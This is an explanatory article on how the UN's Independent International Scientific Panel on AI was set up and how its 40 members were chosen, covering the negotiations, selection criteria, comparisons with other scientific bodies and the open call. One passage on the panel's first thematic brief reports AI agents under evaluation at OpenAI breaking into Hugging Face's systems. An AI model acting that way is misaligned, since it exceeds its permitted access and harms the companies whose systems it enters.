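# How the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were chosen

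## What is the panel, and what must its members do?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence ("the panel") is a United Nations body of 40 experts who assess what research has found about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first members, voting 117 to 2 for a list of 40 names that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed after an open call for applicants. The members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government, company or institution. They write reports for governments and the public, but the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the UN's *FAQ*.

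### The UN bodies behind the panel

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Most of the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, but it can set up new UN bodies, assign their tasks and appoint their members. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and carries out the work that the Assembly and other UN organs assign. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has held the post since 2017.

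Three other organisations recur in the panel's history. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is part of the Secretariat and lists the panel among its main work on AI governance. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, leads it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a separate UN agency that sets technical standards for communications networks and coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It also works on AI standards and runs the yearly AI for Good summit. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, works mostly on the ethical side of AI, and its member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

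Governments did not want to leave the panel's support to ODET alone. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that UN entities compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and that states wanted them to handle administration and logistics without steering the experts. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), therefore has the Secretary-General draw on staff from across the UN system. ODET still coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", a slightly broader role than the one Oweke describes.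 The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

### From an advisory group to a resolution

A temporary group called the High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed the panel. Guterres convened it in October 2023 and gave it 12 months to recommend how the world should govern AI. The UN chose the group's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. The group published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

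The Advisory Body began its case for a panel by noting that companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do. It argued that pooling scientific knowledge works best at the global level. It also checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

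Its first recommendation was an independent panel of experts from many disciplines, who would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. It cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments and others could discuss the panel's reports.

States took up both ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with an annex on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, states committed to a multidisciplinary panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

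That left the working details to further talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025 and the first full draft to 19 March. By 12 May, delegations had reached their fifth reading. The Assembly adopted the result by consensus in August, so the recorded vote in February 2026 was about the appointments, not the panel's creation.

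The Advisory Body had proposed a quarterly research digest on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and separate reports on new risks as they emerged. The resolution that negotiators agreed on, 79/325, requires only one report a year and leaves anything further to the panel members' judgement. The negotiators also reduced the Dialogue to a yearly meeting.

### What the members must produce

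The yearly report summarizes existing research. Members collect and weigh what others have published, and resolution 79/325 does not task them with running experiments or testing AI systems themselves. The report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the panel should answer questions that bear on governments' decisions without recommending what to decide. It could set out the evidence on whether a certain safeguard works, but telling states to make that safeguard compulsory would go beyond the mandate.

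The panel's first thematic brief showed how thin this boundary is. Thematic briefs are shorter papers on single issues, which the panel may publish between annual reports when it sees a need. The first, released on 21 September 2026, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief itself keeps to findings and to a review of safety practices in other high-risk sectors. Panel member Qinghua Lu went further in the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". She did not name a law or a regulator, but this is closer to advice than to a summary of evidence.

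Publishing quickly also meant less checking. The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The panel must also present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation on AI there, but they do not make binding rules. The panel's two Co-Chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear the views of member states. They first did so on 19 June 2026.

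The opening lines of resolution 79/325 restrict the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons. The resolution has no rule for technology with both civilian and military uses, which includes much of AI, so the members will have to decide for themselves what counts as non-military.

The panel's mandate resembles that of the IPCC, which also summarises research for governments. In the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel has one year, and no government approves its text. According to Oweke, heavy government involvement can damage a scientific body's credibility, but policymakers may ignore the findings of a body with no link to governments. The AI panel leans towards independence, which makes the choice of its 40 members more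 important because governments cannot correct the text later.

### Time, pay and term

Applicants had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. At the June briefing, Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Assembly that most members attended two or three meetings a week in the first months (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatic record). The members had split into seven working groups by theme, and each chose the group that best fitted their expertise. All 40 also met weekly, and a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions about the text.

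Members are not paid for this work. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the role as "a non-remunerated position". Members therefore depend on other income, often from the universities and companies that employ them, which is one reason applicants had to disclose their interests.

Funding for the panel as a whole is also tight. The Secretary-General must support it within existing resources, and resolution 79/325 encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed. One stated purpose of the contributions is to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. When he addressed the Assembly, Bengio asked for funds for more in-person meetings.

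The members serve for three years, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the UN's press release on the appointment. Resolution 79/325 contains nothing on whether they can serve again.

### From the resolution to the preliminary report

The panel released its first publication just over ten months after it was created, and its members were in place for fewer than five of those months.

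| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Global Dialogue in New York and opens the call for applicants |
| 31 October 2025 | The open call closes |
| 4 February 2026 | Guterres submits the list of 40 nominees |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the nominees, and their term begins |
| 3 March 2026 | The panel holds its first meeting, online, and elects Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs |
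| April 2026 | The members meet in person for the first time, in Madrid |
| 19 June 2026 | The Co-Chairs brief the Assembly |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report |

The panel's *Preliminary Report* has findings in seven areas, one for each working group, ranging from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security, human rights and children. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Ressa had told the Assembly in June to read the text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to settle near the middle. The panel presented the report less than a week after publication at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

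UN pages differ on whether this was the panel's first annual report. In its FAQ, written before the release, the UN promised an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. Bengio told the Assembly that the time between February and July was too short for a comprehensive assessment, so the members had decided on a preliminary one, and the first annual report would follow in 2027. His account is the better guide because it fits the title under which the panel published the text.

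The panel plans to have it ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Preparations for that meeting have begun. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as its Co-Chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University. They have a harder job than their predecessors from El Salvador and Estonia, who closed the first Dialogue in September with an 18-page summary|

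 of the talks, the subject of the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The new Co-Chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

The UN calls the panel a standing body, but the last paragraph of resolution 79/325 lets the Assembly use the same review to consider whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The members' term ends about 17 months after the review.

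## Why does the Secretary-General propose the members and the General Assembly appoint them?

The procedure is a compromise between governments that disagreed about how much say they should have in choosing scientists. Developing countries wanted states to elect the panel's leaders, while richer countries wanted to keep governments out of the selection. The diplomats who led the talks first proposed a panel with two committees, then a separate committee to choose the members. In June 2025 they switched to the current method, though the criteria kept changing until August. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends exactly as many people as there are seats, and the General Assembly appoints them.

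### What governments wanted

As early as 19 February, the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries that Oweke represented, asked for a structure like that of the IPCC (Group of 77, 2025). Every member state would have a seat in a plenary, which would elect a bureau, a small group to lead the work, with fair shares for each region. The scientists in the working groups would be independent and would go through a nomination and review process similar to the IPCC's.

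The two ambassadors who led the talks, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, had a different process in mind. On 28 February they circulated a summary of the discussions so far, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It described experts chosen on scientific merit through "an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee". At the next meeting, on 14 March, the Group of 77 said that it "strongly rejects" such a committee. The Group saw no role for one because states would elect the bureau and fixed criteria would govern the choice of scientists.

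The Group argued that the panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Its members make up about two-thirds of the Assembly, so it also had a practical interest in elections, although it did not mention this in its statements.

Richer states resisted, and Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He negotiated for one side, but the European Union gave a similar account. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the bloc had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence, according to the UN press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

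Oweke is less exact about his own side's position. He recalls a request for "a tenuous link" between governments and the panel, plus a greater role in nominating experts. But in February and March 2025 the Group had asked for a stronger link, with a plenary of governments and an elected leadership. It probably lowered its demands as the talks went on.

There were reasonable concerns on both sides about giving governments a say in who sits on the panel. Governments may know of capable researchers whom a UN office in New York doesn't, and they are more likely to use a report if they helped choose its writers. But they can nominate people for their loyalty, and a scientist whose career depends on a ministry may hesitate to sign findings that embarrass it. There was less disagreement about companies. Oweke says most governments wanted to protect the panel from large technology firms.

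### From two committees to one list

The ambassadors issued the first full text, known as the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced it paragraph by paragraph in its response. The draft proposed a 60-person panel made up of "an Expert Committee of twenty members appointed by the Secretary-General" and "an Advisory Committee of forty members elected by the General Assembly". The Secretary-General would invite nominations for the Expert Committee from states, other interested parties and international networks of AI experts. The Assembly would divide the Advisory Committee's seats equally among the five regional groups the UN uses for elections, giving each group eight seats.

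Under the draft, members elected by states would have outnumbered appointed ones by two to one, but they would have had little control. The appointed Expert Committee would define the research areas, oversee everything the panel published and assign the members of both committees to working groups. The Secretary-General would also name its two chairs. The elected Advisory Committee was only to "contribute to the Panel's outputs led by the Expert Committee".

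Many civil society groups thought even this gave governments too large a role. Seven organisations and three individual researchers objected to the "government-centric approach" in a letter of 4 April, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). ARTICLE 19 is a group that defends freedom of expression. The signatories feared that the Advisory Committee could weaken the findings, because the draft did not define what the committee would contribute. They asked for safeguards against companies as well as states, and pointed out that experts have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that is not truly independent.

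Business groups shared the worry about politics but wanted more seats for industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, called it "essential that the Panel include representatives from industry", where much of the expertise is. CCIA (2025) therefore proposed adding the word "multistakeholder" to the description of both committees. The ICC similarly noted that many advances in AI come from companies, and it asked for an open application process for the Advisory Committee. It also welcomed the rule that members serve in a personal capacity, which is hard to reconcile with its request for "representatives of the private sector" because members serving in that capacity do not represent anyone else.

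The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed a neater way to separate politics from science. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups. Governments would have been openly represented on the council, whereas under the zero draft they would have elected individuals and relied on them to act independently of the states that had voted for them.

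The ambassadors' first revision, of 15 May, instead merged the two committees into one panel of 40, whose members would be chosen by an "Independent Appointment Committee" of 20 people. States would nominate and elect ten of the 20, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The election would take place in a new "Plenary on AI", a General Assembly body that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and give it input. These details come from *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy.

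The design offered something to both camps. The plenary resembled the one the Group of 77 had requested, and the appointment committee made governments' role in the final choice less direct. Neither half of the committee had a majority on its own. But the design required a long chain of appointments for a panel that was supposed to keep up with a fast-moving technology. States would have had to set up the plenary and elect their ten committee members before the committee could begin to choose the 40.

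Delegations discussed this version at three meetings in late May. On 4 June the ambassadors dropped the plenary and the appointment committee. Under the second revision of the UN General Assembly draft, the Secretary-General would invite applications through a "criteria-based open call" and then propose a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. In choosing them, he would give due consideration to "nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations". The covering letter from Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) describes the changes as a mix of states' own edits and "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement, but does not explain the choice of the Secretary-General.

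The arrangement probably appealed to both camps because the Secretary-General works for all member states, so neither was handing the choice to the other. It may also have helped that his staff could weigh 40 people against each other as a group, which is hard to do in an election where each region campaigns for its own candidates. The Assembly's vote gave governments a formal say, which they did not have in 2023, when the UN chose the Advisory Body's members without a vote.

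The draft does not define "closed list". In elections the term usually means that voters accept or reject a list as a whole and cannot choose among the names. That suits a panel with rules about balance, because replacing one nominee can change the number of women, the share of a region and the mix of disciplines at once.

Few people outside the negotiations liked the second revision. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that signed the April letter, had welcomed the appointment committee. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June, called the revision "a clear regression" towards a "more state-centric appointment process". This is only half right, because states gained the power to appoint the panel but lost the plenary and their ten seats on the appointment committee, and the Secretary-General and his staff would now choose the members.

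Fourteen civil society organisations from the global South made a better-targeted criticism. In their joint statement, included in Freedom Forum's *FF joins Global South organizations to express concerns on UN AI Panel*, they accepted that the Secretary-General would lead the selection and asked for "clear public criteria" and protection against political interference. Outsiders need to know the criteria when a single office chooses the members. The organisations also wanted the appointment committee restored. Developing countries had rejected a selection committee in March, so the organisations disagreed with their own governments on this point.

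According to Global Partners Digital, the Group of 77 also objected, saying in June that it could not support the draft and stressing the leading role of member states and help for developing countries with their own AI policies.

### What changed between June and August

The basic procedure stayed the same from the second revision onwards. The later changes concerned the limits on whom the Secretary-General could choose and how much weight government nominations carried.

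| Text | Nominations from states | Limits on selection | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June | "Due consideration", along with "other nominations" | None | Open call and "closed list" |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As before | Two members per nationality, no UN employees | "Closed" removed, "timebound" added |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Clause removed | Two members per affiliation, no UN employees | "Published" call, attention to levels of technological development |
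| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | "Due consideration", with no mention of other nominations | Two members per nationality or affiliation, no UN employees | As in revision 4 |

The third revision of the UN General Assembly draft removed the word "closed", but this made little practical difference. The draft still called for 40 names for 40 seats, so the Assembly would have no extra candidates to choose from.

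Of all the drafts, the fourth revision, dated 17 July, kept governments furthest from the selection. It dropped the reference to nominations from member states and instead required the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", including developing countries. Developing countries would have had a stronger claim to seats, but their governments would have had no special role in filling them. The deletion was easy to miss, and CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the new wording on technological development but not the removal of the nominations clause.

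Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández hoped this draft would be the last. They put it under a "silence procedure", which meant that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one probably did, because a fifth revision followed. That revision, in a file with 1 August in its name, accompanies the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), which presented the draft resolution later that month.

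State nominations were back in the text by the time of the vote, and in one respect their position was stronger than in June. The earlier drafts had also mentioned "other nominations", for instance from universities or scientific academies, but the final text mentions only nominations from member states.

The Group of 77 seems the most likely to have insisted on this arrangement, though this is not certain. On 26 August, after eight months of talks in which Kenya had represented it, the group told the Assembly that its flexibility should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on core priorities. It recalled its emphasis on "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and then joined the consensus.

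The limit by nationality also returned, alongside the one by affiliation. Without it, the Secretary-General could have chosen ten Americans from ten different universities. The affiliation limit was still needed to prevent him from choosing, for example, four employees of the same multinational company who had different nationalities.

### The criteria in paragraph 3

Paragraph 3 of the resolution sets three fixed rules that anyone can check against the list of members: there must be 40 names, no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN system. Everything else in the paragraph is a matter of judgement, which the General Assembly left to the Secretary-General.

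**Expertise.** Members need "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". The paragraph sets no minimum qualification, such as a doctorate or a number of publications. "Related fields" is broad enough to admit people who have never built an AI system, such as Co-Chair Maria Ressa, a journalist.

It is unclear whether an interdisciplinary perspective requires each member to work across several disciplines or the 40 to cover them together. The second reading is easier to apply and fits paragraph 1, which calls the panel itself "multidisciplinary". Under that reading, a specialist in one narrow area of machine learning could still qualify.

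The resolution sets no quotas for geographical or gender balance. The zero draft would have given the five regional groups equal numbers of seats on the elected committee. The final text leaves open whether a balanced list should follow the number of states in each region, their populations or an equal split. States that feel left out can therefore argue that the list is unbalanced, but they can't cite a required number of members.

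The Secretary-General must take into account candidacies from countries at different levels of technological development, but he does not have to reserve seats for them. Without this requirement, a regionally balanced list could draw only on the most advanced economy in each region.

The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, which means that he must look seriously at the nominees but does not have to accept any of them. Applicants without government support remain eligible. The resolution does not explain how a state should nominate someone or how many people it may name. This was a modest result for the Group of 77, which had initially asked for elections.

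The limit of two members per nationality or affiliation prevents any country from dominating the panel, including the United States and China, where much of the leading AI research takes place. The wording includes no rule for counting people with two nationalities or professors who also work part-time at a company. The limit applies to each employer separately, so it does not cap the total number of members from the technology industry.

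The bar on UN employees keeps out staff of agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, which fits governments' wish to stop UN bodies from steering the experts. The wording does not exclude people who advise the UN but are not employed by it. The UK government has described Yoshua Bengio, the other Co-Chair, as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

The Secretary-General had to launch a "published criteria-based open call", which partly meets civil society's request for public criteria. The paragraph requiring the call does not oblige him to name the reviewers, release scores or explain why some applicants were chosen over others. It also sets no date for "time-bound", but the Assembly appointed the members less than six months after adopting the resolution.

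Paragraph 2 adds that candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

These criteria can conflict. Choosing by scientific reputation alone would probably produce a list dominated by a few countries, while requiring perfect regional balance might exclude some of the strongest researchers. The resolution does not specify which criterion should take priority. In its FAQ, the UN describes assessing expertise first, then selecting candidates with the other criteria in mind. That order is sensible, but the UN chose it without instruction from the Assembly.

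The paragraph also includes no procedure for replacing a single nominee or for dealing with a list that the Assembly rejects. Governments can object to an individual, but the text gives them no obvious way to act on that objection except by opposing the whole list.

Dropping two features of the zero draft also changed how much the choice of members matters. The ambassadors had planned a shorter first term for the Expert Committee so that its members would not all leave together. The final text omits this, and the terms of all 40 members end on the same day. The Secretary-General also lost the power to name the chairs. The members now elect them, so he can influence the panel's leadership only through the members he proposes.

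### How other scientific bodies choose their experts

The main alternative was the IPCC's model, which the Group of 77 had wanted to borrow. The IPCC's members are governments, and it recruits scientists to write each assessment. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau elected by the governments oversees the selection. The biodiversity platform IPBES, which assesses research on nature and its value to people, works in a similar way. Its member states elect an expert panel, which selects authors from candidates nominated by governments and other organisations. Oweke describes both bodies as giving separate roles to governments, to a leadership that governments appoint, and to experts, who remain responsible for judging the evidence.

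This gives the reports a political weight that the AI panel will find hard to match, because a government cannot easily dismiss the work of people it helped to nominate, under leaders it helped to elect. The large number of authors also allows for specialists on narrow subjects, whereas the AI panel's 40 members have to cover all of AI. But governments can shape the pool of candidates before any scientific judgement begins, and a researcher who has criticised a government may struggle to get its nomination. Setting up a plenary and an elected bureau also takes time, which would have made it very difficult for the AI panel to produce its first report within months, as it had to.

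The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the safety of advanced AI, began much faster. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. Governments are involved through an advisory panel, which, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, consists of representatives nominated by the 30 nations invited to the summit, together with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The representatives advise the chair on the content and promote the findings at home. Canada, for example, nominated its chief science adviser, and Brazil nominated a professor of computer science.

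Here the people whom governments choose do not lead the work. This protects the text from government influence while still giving governments a reason to read it. But much then depends on one chair and on the government that picked him. The method also leaves out the more than 160 UN member states that were not among the 30. And the body has to wait for governments to name people. In July 2025, Australia's entry was still marked "Awaiting nomination".

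The body most similar to the UN's panel is the EU's scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications for 60 places with renewable two-year terms. The Commission, the EU's executive, selected the members itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's explainer *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), each country in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area must have one to three experts on the panel, and at least 80% of the experts must come from these countries.

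The EU can give each country a stake by guaranteeing it a seat, without holding an election. The UN could not do this because the panel has 40 places and the UN has 193 member states. However carefully the Secretary-General chooses, roughly four in five states will have no national on the panel, so the General Assembly's vote has to give them a stake.

The EU is stricter about ties to companies. Its experts may have no conflicts of interest with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. UN candidates must disclose such interests, but a job at an AI company does not disqualify them. The difference makes sense because the two panels have different roles. The European experts help enforce a law and can formally alert regulators to risks from a particular company's model, so an employee of that company or a rival could hardly take part.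 The UN panel summarises research and has no power over anyone, so it can include people who know from the inside how companies build advanced models, although readers then have more reason to ask whose interests a member has in mind.

One clear advantage of the UN's method is speed. The Assembly appointed the panel 20 weeks after the open call began. The Commission took almost a year, from launching its call on 16 June 2025 to announcing its 60 experts on 1 June 2026, even though it did not need the approval of 193 governments.

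The open call also compares well with government nominations on expertise, because a researcher can apply without knowing anyone in a ministry. The UN's process is weaker on independence at the moment of selection. In the IPCC, many governments share control over who leads the work and can watch each other. For the UN panel, a single office decides how to weigh the criteria against one another, so confidence in the panel depends heavily on confidence in that office.

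The clause on state nominations also exposes the panel to some of the IPCC's difficulties. Members nominated by governments serve in a personal capacity like everyone else, but other governments may still associate them with the state that nominated them. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine supported the initiative but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

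## How were more than 2,600 applicants reduced to 40?

All 40 members came through the open call. They filled in an online form and emailed a short CV. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Guterres submitted the list to the General Assembly 96 days after the application deadline. The UN has been fairly open about how people could apply and what it was looking for, but it has disclosed much less about the review, which eliminated more than 98% of applicants.

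### The open call

The call ran for a little over five weeks, from 25 September to 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 October 2025. The UN looked for people in three broad groups of expertise:

- **Artificial intelligence:** machine learning methods, generative AI, robotics, computer vision and language, as well as safety, security and links to neuroscience.
- **Applied AI:** uses in science (such as health, climate and agriculture), in engineering and industry, and in "digital society", a heading that includes misinformation and online harms.
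- **Related fields:** the assessment of AI's risks and its effects on society, the economy and the environment, plus ethics, rights and governance, including international law.

The UN did not reserve places for any group, and the groups overlap. "AI security and infrastructure" comes under both the first and last headings. The middle group, applied AI, is broader than its name suggests, so Maria Ressa, a journalist known for her work on disinformation, could have qualified under it without relying on the looser "related fields".

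Applicants had to complete an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The UN published an overview of the form's questions in advance and warned that anyone who missed either step would be ineligible. The same rules presumably applied to famous applicants such as Yoshua Bengio, whom the UN describes as the world's most cited computer scientist.

The language rule probably made little difference to computer scientists, who mostly publish in English. It was more of an obstacle for lawyers, officials and campaigners who work in French, Arabic or Spanish, all official UN languages. The three-page limit was a practical necessity, since 2,600 CVs could still fill 7,800 pages. It may have helped younger applicants a little, because senior professors could not submit 30-page publication lists.

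The UN told applicants that it would contact "candidates under consideration" directly. This suggests that officials drew up some kind of shortlist before they chose the 40, but the UN has not disclosed how many people it contacted or whether it held interviews.

### National recruitment drives

The call described only one way to apply, as an individual. But under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, so governments had a reason to organise them.

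Algeria's government sought applications systematically. A ministry circular posted by the University of Jijel (2025) refers to a message from Amar Bendjama, Algeria's ambassador to the UN, about the call. The circular asked for at least seven applications from each of the country's three regional groups of universities and ten from the state directorate for research. That made at least 31 applications for a maximum of two seats. They were due by noon on 20 October because the ministry of higher education wanted to validate them before the "official online submission".

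This procedure made government nominations hard to distinguish from individual applications. An Algerian professor with the ministry's approval still had to use the UN's online form, and could look much like someone who had applied alone unless the government also wrote to the UN. The procedure also gave officials a chance to stop applicants they disliked, although researchers could bypass them by applying directly on the UN website.

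Portugal's public science funder, FCT, was less involved. Its *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave researchers the deadline, the link and the email address, and left the rest to them. It wrongly described the panel, which the General Assembly created, as belonging to ITU, ODET and UNESCO, but the mistake suggests that in October people already associated the three bodies with the selection.

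Neither drive led to a seat. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists no Algerian or Portuguese members, so Guterres did not propose anyone from his own country, Portugal.

### The review by three UN bodies

On the day of the appointment, Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN had selected the members "after independent review" by ITU, ODET and UNESCO. He did not explain what made the review independent.

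If he meant independent of himself, this is only partly true. ODET is part of his own Secretariat. ITU and UNESCO are more distant from him, since each has its own head and governing body of member states, but they are still part of the UN system, and he mentions nobody from outside it. He may instead have meant that each body reviewed the applications separately. That would have been a useful check, because no office could have got its preferred candidate selected without convincing the other two.

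The same three bodies now provide staff for the panel's secretariat, so they helped to choose the people they support. They might have preferred applicants who seemed easy to work with. The risk is modest because the secretariat cannot direct the scientific work. But governments had wanted to stop UN bodies from steering the experts, and helping to choose the experts also gave these bodies some influence.

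If one person from each body had spent ten minutes on every application, they would have needed about 1,300 hours in total, or more than seven months of full-time work for a single person. A small team could have done that between the end of October and early February, but it would have had little time to review most applications a second time.

It is also unclear how many of the difficult choices the three bodies left to the Secretary-General. They could have given him scores, a shortlist of 100 people or a finished list of 40. Under the resolution, he was responsible for the recommendation whichever he received.

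### Merit first, then balance

In the UN FAQ, assessing expertise comes before balancing the list. Special Envoy Amandeep Gill gave journalists a similar account on 4 February, according to Lennon's UN News report, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. Gill said that the experts were chosen for their globally recognised expertise, and that geography and gender were also considered.

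This differs from taking the 40 applicants with the highest marks. The following example, including its people, countries and scores, is invented, and the UN has not confirmed that its reviewers used scores. A panel has four seats, and no more than two members may share a nationality. Eight people apply, and they need at least 80 points out of 100 to count as qualified.

| Applicant | Country | Gender | Score | Ranking alone | Ranking with the limit of two | Merit, then balance |
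|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | Man | 96 | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| Q | A | Man | 95 | Seat | Seat | – |
| R | A | Woman | 93 | Seat | – | Seat |
| S | B | Man | 91 | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| T | A | Woman | 90 | – | – | – |
| U | C | Man | 86 | – | Seat | – |
| V | D | Woman | 84 | – | – | Seat |
| W | E | Woman | 74 | – | – | – |

Ranking alone gives country A three of the four seats. If each country is limited to two seats, R loses hers to U, the highest-ranked remaining applicant from another country, and all four members are men. If the selectors instead treat everyone with 80 points or more as qualified and then look for a balanced group, they can choose P, R, S and V. This group has two women and represents three countries, and the average score falls only from about 94 to 91. W is not chosen under any method. Although she is the only applicant from country E, the selectors cannot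 choose her for balance because she did not pass the merit review.

More than one group is balanced, though. Selectors who cared more about geography could take R, S, U and V, who come from four countries and also include two women. P would then lose his seat despite having the highest score. Paragraph 3 of the resolution does not favour either group, so the selectors must use their judgement.

The real selectors had much more room for judgement than this. With more than 2,600 applicants for 40 seats, the UN probably had several times as many well-qualified people as it needed, so it could balance the list without accepting weak members. But this also means that expertise alone cannot explain why one strong applicant got a seat and another did not.

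The EU was more explicit about the order when it recruited for its own panel under the AI Act. The European Commission's (2025) call guaranteed each country a seat only if a national who met the criteria could be found, so applicants knew in advance that nationality could not make up for missing expertise. The UN's call listed expertise and balance together as grounds for selection and did not mention two stages.

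### The letter and the press conference

Guterres sent the list to the President of the General Assembly with a letter. Rappler, the Philippine news site that Ressa co-founded, quoted from the letter on 5 February 2026. In the quoted passage, Guterres confirms that everyone on the list had answered the open call and repeats the criteria of paragraph 3 almost word for word, including the limit of two and the bar on UN employees. He was assuring governments that he had followed their rules, but he did not describe how he had applied them.

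The letter is not among the United Nations' *Letters* from the Assembly's President for those weeks. It may still be public, because the UN usually issues the Secretary-General's letters as Assembly documents.

On the day he submitted the list, Guterres told reporters in New York that the 40 people on it came from every region (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He listed some of their fields, including machine learning, public health, cybersecurity and childhood development, and thanked ODET, ITU and UNESCO for their "vital support". He first mentioned a review by the three bodies after the Assembly had voted.

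None of the reporters' questions in the transcript were about how he had chosen the 40. They asked how the UN could pay for the panel when it was running out of money, whether the United States would pay its dues, what role India had in AI, and how the panel would deal with the use of AI in Gaza.

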